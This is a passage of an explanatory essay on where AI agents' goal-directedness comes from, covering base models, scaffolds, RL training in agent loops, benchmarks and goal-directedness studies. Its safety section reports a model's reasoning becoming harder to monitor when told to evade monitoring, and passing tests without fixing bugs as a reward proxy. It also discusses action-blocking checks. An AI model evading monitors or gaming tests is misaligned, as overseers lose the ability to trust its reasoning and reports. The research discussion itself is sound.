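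For Claim C, the low score is more interesting, because the developers had put no agent trajectories into the first two stages, yet the model could fix one bug in ten. Even after the first stage, which was general text, it must have been able to fix a few, because its success rate rose by 2.23 points over the last third of that stage. These runs also had a borrowed opening, and a recent web crawl may contain agent logs that nobody put there on purpose. With those reservations, this is a modern predictor doing professional work in a loop, though badly, without planned exposure to agents.

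Several developers now add agent records before post-training, in a stage often called mid-training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, continued the pretraining of Qwen3-30B on about 300 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning text, including discarded runs from post-training datasets. They also note that GLM-4.5's mid-training included synthetic agent trajectories, so the GLM base model in the table above may have been trained on them.

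The training can overlap closely with the tests. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes mid-training a Qwen model on runs collected in five scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, the two that Qin and colleagues adapted for SWE-bench. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), combining agent runs with records of pull requests (proposed code changes) in mid-training raised a 72-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench Verified score by 7.7 points, with no supervised fine-tuning afterwards. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that a 2-billion-parameter base model with agentic pretraining came close to a Qwen3 base model twice its size on the APTBench questions.

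This makes the phrase "trained only to predict" less useful than it sounds. Su and colleagues trained their model to predict the next token, the ordinary pretraining objective, on records of planning and tool use. The model is still a predictor by the strict definition, since it continues sequences as its training data would. But if those sequences record agents at work, it has learned to act by learning to predict, and Claim C is almost trivially true of it. The claim would be surprising if it held for a predictor of ordinary human writing.

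### A model that stops at 1930

One way to get such a predictor is to train a model on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. Some later text slipped in, and the model's output shows a little knowledge of the Second World War, but the training data presumably contains no agent logs and next to nothing about computers.

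The researchers gave a series of such models a standard set of short Python exercises, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 100 tries was right. The models solved a few, far fewer than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case the prompt contained a function for encoding a message, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is much simpler than finding a bug in somebody else's project.

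The 1930 model can also learn to fix software bugs from agent records, as the pseudonymous developer ricdomolm reports in *talkie-1930-coder*. After fine-tuning on 100,000 recorded runs of software agents, the model, running in mini-swe-agent, fixed 4.48% of 446 SWE-bench Verified bugs. A companion model pretrained on web-style text and given the same fine-tuning fixed 5.75%, a difference not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. This isn't a test of Claim C, because the fine-tuning taught both models to act, but it suggests that, for a model this size, the agent records mattered more than whether the pretraining text had mentioned software. Both models were so weak, though, that a real advantage for web text might not show up.

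Programming is an unfair test for a model trained on text up to 1930. A fairer test would have talkie's base model play a text game about household chores, as PaLM did in 2022, with a few worked examples and no modern appliances. Its training text should cover household facts such as where people keep mugs. If it looked for a mug in one place, didn't find it, and then looked in another, that would be better evidence for Claim C than another bug fix by a 2026 base model.

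### Getting to the end of the task

Base models perform worst late in a task. Qin and colleagues compared two of their base models with the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified and measured how often, in percent, each model did the following.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
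| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted the work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

Qin and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive, not controlled. The base models ran in ASAP, with a borrowed opening and the hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold. The help probably improves the base models' results, but the protocols differ in other ways, so the size of each gap is uncertain.

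The base models could edit code and run tests, but they were much less likely to respond to a failed test by editing again, when a person who wanted the bug fixed would try something else. They also often failed to submit their work. Qwen's base model fixed 34.2% of the bugs but submitted its work in only 20.6% of runs, so in at least about one run in seven it had a working fix that it never submitted. The program graded the code anyway. Most of those runs presumably hit the 30-step limit.

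In a closer look at 300 runs, 63% of the patches from MiMo's base model were correct, compared with 44% of Qwen's. But MiMo produced no patch in a third of its runs, often after long and repetitive exploration. If it had produced patches in those runs too, and they had been correct at the same rate, it would have solved 63% of the sample instead of 42%. That estimate is generous, since the model probably stalled on the harder bugs. Even so, some of its shortfall looks like a failure to use an ability it had, and so a failure of goal-directedness.

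A modest amount of training helps the weakest models most. In the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples raised Gemma 4 26B from 7.1% to 18.7% and Qwen3-30B from 7.4% to 19.6%, but Qwen3.5-35B only from 34.2% to 37.5%. Qwen3.5-35B may have gained less because its pretraining had already included something similar, but its developers have not fully disclosed how they trained it.

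### One try against 128

Another experiment separates what a base model can do from what it does reliably. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on WebShop and two tests of tool use, BFCL and ACEBench. The base models were given a light scaffold, with a simple prompt and a parser that tolerates sloppy tool calls. In a check on eight of the models, the scaffold raised the average success rate per try on BFCL from 5.6% to 15.6%. It made little difference on ACEBench, where the models were already doing well.

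The post-trained models usually solved more tasks on a single try. With up to 128 tries per task, the base models often caught up, and in most settings they eventually solved more tasks at least once. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B found the right product at least once for over 85% of the requests, compared with 56% for the post-trained version.

| WebShop tasks, Gemma 4 31B | Base | Post-trained |
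|---|---|---|
| Solved on every try | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved on some tries | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training had pushed success rates on individual tasks towards 0 or 100 per cent, which Oh and colleagues call sharpening. By their measure, base models gained more from repeated tries than their post-trained versions did in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. The effect grows with model size. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base Gemma overtook its post-trained version after about three tries, while the 4-billion-parameter one had not done so after 128.

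The post-trained models' results call for some caution because Oh and colleagues switched off those models' extended reasoning to keep the comparison even. A weak agent given 128 tries may also succeed by luck. But luck can't explain much of the WebShop result, because the shop has over a million products, although its search engine narrows the choice considerably.

The pattern fits the account of a predictor as a mixture of possible writers, some competent and some not. The same mixture produces predictor-policy incoherence. Each run draws a somewhat different writer, so over many runs most tasks get a competent one at least once, but almost none get one every time. Post-training then seems to make the model write as the same competent writer on each run, more than it creates the ability, and it loses some solutions that the mixture would have found.

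How much a wrapped base model could do therefore depends on whether people can tolerate its failures. Someone searching for a flaw in a program can run thousands of attempts in private and use a simple check to find the one that worked. An agent that sends emails or moves money gets one attempt, and other people see the result, so a base model in a loop would mostly fail at such tasks.

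## Training models inside the loop: coding and computer-use agents

The base models that Qin and colleagues tested could edit code and run tests, but they often did nothing after a test failed and often never submitted their work. Since 2024, developers have trained models to avoid such lapses. They run the model on a task in an agent loop until it stops, check the result automatically, and update the weights to make the actions in successful runs more likely. This method, reinforcement learning on whole trajectories, is the main difference between the wrappers of 2023 and the coding and computer-use agents of 2024 to 2026.

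GPT-4, the model inside AutoGPT, had learned from human ratings of its replies. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of methods for building agents, that such training works well for following instructions in a single turn. It works badly for long tasks, where the only clear feedback comes at the end and a choice at the third step may decide the outcome at the fortieth. GPT-4's post-training had therefore done little to prepare it for the long tasks AutoGPT gave it.

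### One training step

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Nvidia trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs inside the OpenHands scaffold.

1. **Task.** The trainers pick 16 bugs from collections of software projects that can run and that come with tests.
2. **Run.** The current model tries each bug 64 times, which makes 1,024 runs. In each run it can search and read files, edit code and run tests, for up to 200 turns. The 64 attempts differ because the model samples its text instead of always writing the likeliest continuation.
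3. **Check.** A program runs the repaired code against the tests. No person reads it.
4. **Reward.** The test results determine each run's reward.
5. **Update.** The training algorithm changes the weights to make the text of the better runs more likely and the text of the worse runs less likely. The next step starts with new bugs and the updated model.

Sang and colleagues describe GRPO, a common method for the update that compares runs on the same task. In its simplest form, a run's credit is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure. If 16 of the 64 runs fix a bug, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If only one run succeeds, its credit is 63/64, or nearly 1. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. That would explain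 why the Nvidia team first ran the model on each bug 16 times, removed the bugs it always fixed, and threw out 90% of those it never fixed.

The credit applies to everything the model wrote during the run, so a pointless detour in a successful run gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Over thousands of runs, the credits for pointless detours roughly cancel, because detours turn up about as often in failures as in successes. Running the tests again after an edit turns up more often in successes, so it gains credit overall. A habit of checking can get into the weights this way without anybody writing a rule for it.

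Developers could train on demonstrations instead, but Sang and colleagues argue that this is hard because writing out a complete, good run for a long task is very expensive, and a model-generated demonstration is limited by that model's abilities. Ordinary pretraining text does not help much either, because people tend to publish questions and answers without the steps in between.

Training on the model's own runs also addresses the stock trader's problem, much as Douglas and colleagues' retraining does. A log of human clicks records what people tend to do on a given screen, and those people may have known something that isn't in the log. When the agent clicks and the environment responds, the log records what happens when this agent makes that click.

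### From SWE-agent to Codex

SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released in 2024, changed the model's interface and left its weights alone. It gave GPT-4 a file viewer that showed about a hundred lines at a time, search commands that returned short results, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The system fixed about 12.5% of the bugs in the original SWE-bench, while earlier systems had fixed under 4%. A year later the same group published mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly all of these tools because newer models didn't need them.

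Meanwhile, model developers had started to sell their own agents. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI followed in May 2025 with a Codex agent that ran on codex-1, a version of its reasoning model o3. OpenAI said it had trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in many environments to produce changes like those of human programmers, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. The model in Codex decides whether to run the tests again, whereas in Voyager, the 2023 Minecraft agent, the scaffold ran the program after every attempt and decided when to try again.

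Control of memory has also shifted toward the model. In BabyAGI, the program decided what to look up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a new arrangement in Codex for sessions that outgrow the model's context. The model keeps notes as it works and can search earlier parts of the session for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. The store is still part of the scaffold, but the model now decides what to write in it and what to look for.

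The Claude models improved steadily on SWE-bench Verified, but newer tests are harder, so progress is difficult to judge from a single score. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, at 83.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scored only 44.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, up from 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the models' makers were describing much larger jobs than fixing single bugs. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

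### Reading screens and clicking

A computer-use agent operates a computer the way a person does. It uses the usual agent loop, except that the program sends the model a screenshot after each step and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing text. It needs no special connection to the software, so it can in principle use any program that a person can.

The first computer-use agents needed outside help to read the screen. In Sang and colleagues' account, AppAgent gave a general-purpose model a structured description of a phone's screen, and Mobile-Agent used separate programs to detect objects and read text. UI-TARS then learned from recorded runs to choose actions directly from the screen, and GUI-Owl added reinforcement learning that rewarded the final outcome.

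Long tasks are hard because small mistakes add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error would finish a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time. Recovering from mistakes, such as by noticing and closing the wrong menu, is therefore at least as important as clicking accurately. Pop-ups and layout changes also complicate training, because a recorded run may later stop working.

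Anthropic released computer use as a beta feature of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The company said that it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and that teaching it to count pixels accurately was critical. The company was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software, including retrying after an obstacle. If such limited training was enough, much of the ability must already have been in the weights, though it is not clear whether it came from pretraining or earlier post-training.

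OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its Operator product, followed in January 2025. OpenAI said the model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

The standard test for computer-use agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop software. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task.

| When | Who or what | Version of the test | Score |
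|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People | Original | 72.4% |
| 2024 | Best model in the original paper | Original | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Original | 38.1% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% |

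The first two figures are from the leaderboard site Steel, which warns readers to check which version of the test any claim of human-level performance is based on. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the test's developers replaced the original with OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 and added OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. XLANG Lab reports that the first upgrade dealt with more than 300 problems, a lot for a test of this size. Some of the rise from 38.1% may therefore come from repaired tasks, and the human score is from the old version. The 86.0% comes from a single run. Still, most of the rise is probably real, because the agents of 2026 also do fairly well on a much harder test.

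That test is OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 20.3%, with different tool settings for the two. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes, both on the tasks that work without internet access. All these scores include partial credit, whereas Epoch AI's chart counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that passed seven of ten checkpoints on every task would score 70% with partial credit and zero on Epoch AI's chart.

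OpenAI says Astra resulted from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional environments. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had come a long way from "aspirationally training for computer use". Neither statement shows how much each kind of training contributed.

Two figures help separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a screen, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%, both without tools, so a better scaffold can't explain the gain. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Fable 5 at 86.0% in a category for models that get no extra description of the screen and cannot act by writing code. The best score on the full leaderboard, which also includes agents with those extras, is 90.2%. The two contributions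 are harder to separate for speed, because OpenAI updated the Codex scaffold at the same time as the model, and its claim of 1.9 times faster browsing covers both changes.

### Training and scaffold taken apart

Sang and colleagues turn this history into two definitions. Both use π_θ, the model's policy, which is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to each possible next action. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is *a* = *f*(π_θ), where *f* is the hand-written program and prompts that constrain what the model proposes. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is π_θ itself, and the developers train it to maximise success at the task. BabyAGI fits the first definition well. No working product fits the second exactly. Codex, for example, still has a program that runs the commands, stores the history and can refuse an action. The definitions are more useful as the ends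 of a scale measuring how many decisions the program makes.

The survey describes a trend in how people build agents, but it doesn't hold a scaffold fixed to measure what training adds. The Nvidia team came closer in a stage where it trained its model to repair code without any loop. The model received a bug report with the relevant files already in the prompt and wrote the repair directly. Most of these bugs had no environment for running the code, so another model judged the repairs.

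| Scaffold on SWE-bench Verified | Before | After training without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless Mini, a fixed sequence of steps | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| OpenHands, an agent loop | 49.8% | 50.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that improvements in code repair generalise across scaffolds. This is plausible, but the gain inside the loop is one percentage point, or five bugs out of 500, and could easily be due to chance. The starting model had also already been trained on examples of software agents working in loops. If the gain is real, it suggests that training improves agents partly by making them better programmers, which increases their ability rather than their goal-directedness.

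Training inside the loop doesn't look impressive here either. The finished model, which had also been trained in OpenHands in steps of 1,024 runs, scored 50.2% there. Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 69.2%, and the Nvidia team lists agentic reinforcement learning as an area to strengthen. So a developer can run the whole procedure and see little benefit on its main test. The amount and quality of the training presumably matter a great deal, but companies seldom disclose either.

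Training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *AgencyBench*, a set of 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, such as developing a board game step by step. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls on average. They ran six models on ten of the scenarios in three scaffolds: their own, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
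|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's scaffold. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had optimised the model and the scaffold for each other, which the result supports but does not prove. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, too small a difference to mean much on ten scenarios. Two models from Chinese companies also did better in Anthropic's scaffold, by 8.6 and 10.6 points. Either that scaffold is good for several models or, as Li and colleagues also suggest, those companies had trained their models to work in it. Claude models also simulated the user and judged written work, though their judgments agreed closely with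 those of human experts on a sample.

If the training explanation is right, part of a 20-point difference between two scaffolds in the earlier grids would come from the model's training, which helps only when the tools are familiar. Attributing the whole difference to the scaffold would then overstate the evidence for Claim B.

The same benchmark also tests recovery from mistakes more directly. When an agent's work fell short, a simulated user told it which requirements it had missed and why. A second round of feedback raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1% to 53.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 9.4%, and Li and colleagues report that it stuck with its mistaken approach. Both models had the same scaffold and the same kind of feedback, so the difference lies in the weights, though it may reflect skill as much as persistence.

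The largest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which Rodionov had tried a small control program. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. It changed two scaffold settings for Astra, which it says do not target this test, but they may account for part of the gain. Rodionov's program had added at most 7.3 points. A scaffold that supplies persistence is apparently useful only until a model no longer needs it.

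### Who expected this in 2023

When AutoGPT appeared, several people who worry about AI risk wrote down what they expected. They disagreed mostly about where the agency would come from.

In the spring of 2023, Seth Herd expected scaffolds to supply the agency that language models lacked. Herd compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no goal-directed agency, no memory for events, and no executive function, the brain's ability to monitor and direct its own thinking. Scripts such as AutoGPT added these missing parts, and Herd thought the parts would strengthen one another. Because such scripts take few resources to write, individuals and small companies could speed up progress.

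Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, made a related argument that summer for systems whose parts each solve a task people can understand and pass on their results in a form people can read. Christiano argued that, at any given level of ability, a system that relies more on this structure and less on a bigger model should be safer, because it is easier to oversee and less likely to hide a plan. Christiano guessed that training the whole system end to end would make only a marginal difference to its performance.

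Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano. He pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work and that breaking a task into parts people could understand hardly ever beat a good prompt. He expected companies to train models end to end on complicated environments, which would move the planning inside the model, where it would be harder to read. He thought that if OpenAI wanted better agents, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps add a little scaffolding afterwards. Another commenter cited Voyager as a counterexample because its parts demonstrably mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that such systems were popular mainly because outsiders couldn't train the models.

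Habryka was right on the main point. The strong agents of 2026 run on models that their makers trained by reinforcement learning on tool use, and a single plain session did better than elaborate search in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests. Herd reached a similar view after OpenAI's o1 appeared, writing that models had needed special training to reason well because people seldom write down their step-by-step thinking. Herd had also expected more interest in better agents and less in better models.

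Herd was right about the form, however. Nearly every product is now a model in a loop with tools and memory, and the planner, actor and rater that helped Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA would have been familiar in 2023. Christiano's forecast of a widening gap between a model's quick answers and what it can do with written reasoning and tools also held up well, but the guess about end-to-end training did not. MiMo's post-trained version fixed about twice as many bugs as its base model. The increase reflects all of post-training and some differences in scaffold, but it is too large to call marginal.

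### What is left of the safety argument

The argument that scaffolded agents are safer than agents trained inside the loop can be right even though the industry has built a mixture of the two.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a long guide to the strategic implications of language models in 2023, listed three possible sources of an agent's agency. The model may be imitating a person in its training text, training may have selected for agency, or a scaffold may supply it explicitly. Cotton-Barratt was fairly relaxed about imitation and hopeful about scaffolds, since anyone can read and rewrite the goals and plans a scaffold stores. He found selection frightening because developers would not know what goals it had produced. He therefore argued that developers should fine-tune models to give honest and useful answers to local questions, but not to bring about results in the world.

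Reinforcement learning on trajectories does what Cotton-Barratt advised against, since the reward depends on the result. Cotton-Barratt also saw that combining such training with a scaffold makes the plans in the scaffold's files less trustworthy if the real agency comes from selection, because the system may have reason to misdescribe what it is doing. Christiano had preferred a milder kind of reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores each action on its merits and the consequences never affect the reward, whereas the unit tests in the Nvidia procedure score the consequences.

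The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave the most detailed version of the argument, claiming that agents built on language models largely avoid three problems. They started from Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI. They argued that language agents should lower this chance by about a factor of ten, and one of their worked examples gave 0.05%.

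Training a model inside the agent loop brings back the problem of reward misspecification. Researchers once tried to teach a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent can be given the task without such a formula, because someone can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and the model can interpret the instruction. Users can still give Codex tasks this way, but the model behind it was trained with a reward formula. Nvidia's reward, for example, uses passing tests as a proxy for a fixed bug, so a run that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug earns the same reward as one that fixes it.

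The second is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that learned to open chests in a world with few keys kept collecting keys in a world with plenty, because collecting keys and opening chests had always gone together in training. A language agent can be told that keys are only a means. This advantage partly survives training, since today's agents still get their goal in words and generally understand it. But a model can understand the instruction and still carry habits from training into situations where they don't belong, and the prompt doesn't list those habits.

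The third problem is that nobody can read a neural network's reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that a language agent's beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in a file. Modern agents write out a lot of their reasoning, which is still much better than nothing. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly told the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra having more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and needing fewer written steps. Astra still seems to struggle to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer is now much weaker for easy tasks but keeps some force for hard ones.

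Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered the worry that the model inside an agent might have goals of its own. They thought it could hardly promote them, because it isn't told that its outputs drive an agent and has no information about the architecture around it. This was fairly accurate for some scaffolds in 2023. It is wrong for Codex, whose prompt describes much of the scaffold, and even more wrong for a model that has been trained in such a scaffold over thousands of runs. They conceded that reinforcement learning agents might perform better and so attract the investment. But they treated reinforcement learning and language agents as alternatives, and the industry combined them.

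The strongest surviving part of the case for scaffolding is its control over a model's actions, rather than its thoughts. The scaffold has to carry out each command or click, so another program can inspect it first and refuse. OpenAI tested this on computer-use tasks it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 22.0% of them on its own and in 4.3% with Auto-review, a check that can block actions. For Astra the figures were 2.4% and 1.8%, so better training removed most of the problem and the check removed a little more. These are a company's tests of its own products, and a check can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. But it doesn't depend on knowing the model's reasoning, and it helped GPT-5.6 Sol more than Astra.

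## Tests of goal-directedness, and whose goal it is

Agents in 2026 finish many more tasks than AutoGPT did, but success rates alone do not show whether they are more goal-directed or just more capable. To separate the two, we need to estimate how well each agent would have done if it had fully used its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight models.

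### Effort compared with ability

Their measure is a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of ability − random return)

The return is the score on the task. In one task, the agent is asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, so the return is the tower's height. Suppose picking two blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, an agent using its abilities fully would reach 18 cm, and the agent actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 2/3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the agent's ability.

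The best possible tower might be 19 cm tall, but an agent that measures badly will sometimes choose the wrong blocks however hard it tries. The formula compares the agent only with its own best, the 18 cm, so a weak agent can score 1 on a task that it does poorly.

To estimate the best return a model could get with its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the tower task, the model can measure any block, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models about this error and said they could measure a block more than once. In a separate test, each model only had to estimate the height of a single block, and the researchers recorded its errors. A simulation then took the true heights from the tower task, added errors drawn from that record, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and added up their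 true heights. The average total over 10,000 rounds is the estimated return at full use of ability.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
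| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers move by move | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the program sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction.

Most of the eight models did not use their abilities fully, although no task had more than five blocks. They fell furthest short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum height of a block.

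GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a given arrangement, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness scores were low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the combined task, but only about as many as expected from their separate tests, and they scored close to 1.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two further tests gave a similar order, apart from some of the Gemini models. In one, a 15-block tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded how far each model rebuilt it. In the other, they counted how many measurements each model took when it could stop at any time. All eight models ran in the same plain loop, with the same goals in the prompt, so the consistent order is decent evidence against Claim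 B. If the loop supplied the goal-directedness, the models should have differed mainly in ability, which the formula is designed to factor out.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers on the information-gathering task when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done. A scaffold that adds encouragement can probably make a model a little more persistent, at least one like this.

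The newest of these models date from early 2025. They ran in a simple scaffold, a LangChain program that passed their actions to the simulated blocks and returned the results, with no planner, separate memory or judge. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, much as a text predictor might continue a transcript by writing both parts. Companies have since trained models for long runs with tools, so the scores may be a poor guide to current agents.

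### Which goal did the model have?

A model may also have been pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of problem is fundamental. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin, and it is hard to tell which from the play. The same is true of the towers. A model that measures each block once is using its abilities badly if its goal is the tallest tower, but quite well if its goal is a fairly tall tower with little effort. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well someone's formal model fits the system.

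Researchers have to choose the goal before they can compute the score. But Everitt and colleagues chose the goal written in their prompt, which is the one a user cares about, and a model's behavior can fit that goal better or worse. Different tasks also ranked the models in the same order, which would be strange if the scores mostly reflected the researchers' choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that testing abilities separately may deal with some of their odder cases, such as a stone that counts as seeking cheese because it couldn't have moved anyway.

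Their point about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of choices. Except in very small games, nobody could calculate the return an agent would get if it fully used its abilities. The formula is therefore of little use for an agent that negotiates or trades with other agents.

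### A map inside the model

Another way to find out what an agent is pursuing is to look at its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An agent that walks into a dead end may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may be trying but have the wrong idea of where it is, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grid navigation. The model received a text grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

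The model chose good moves less often on bigger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.

Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key on it about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in a game. If so, this is a small case of a goal from the weights competing with the one in the prompt.

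The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from the model's activations. One probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It was vague about walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were each less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. Other probes predicted some of the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, they got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, they got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1%.

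The researchers next checked the model's moves against the rough map that the probe had found. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the rough one, so many of the failures may have come from errors about position. In an open grid, though, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random wrong move would often be right on a slightly wrong map. The share was lowest, at 37%, in the mazes, where there are fewer good moves.

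The model could also hold a map without having a goal. The grid was in its prompt, and a model that had to describe the grid would presumably encode the position of the goal square too. The planned moves are better evidence of a goal. But the researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing those in a single layer at the marker tokens between the prompt and the answer, where the probes had found the map, did not change the moves. The probes may therefore be detecting a by-product of the process that chooses the moves.

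### Losing the goal on the way

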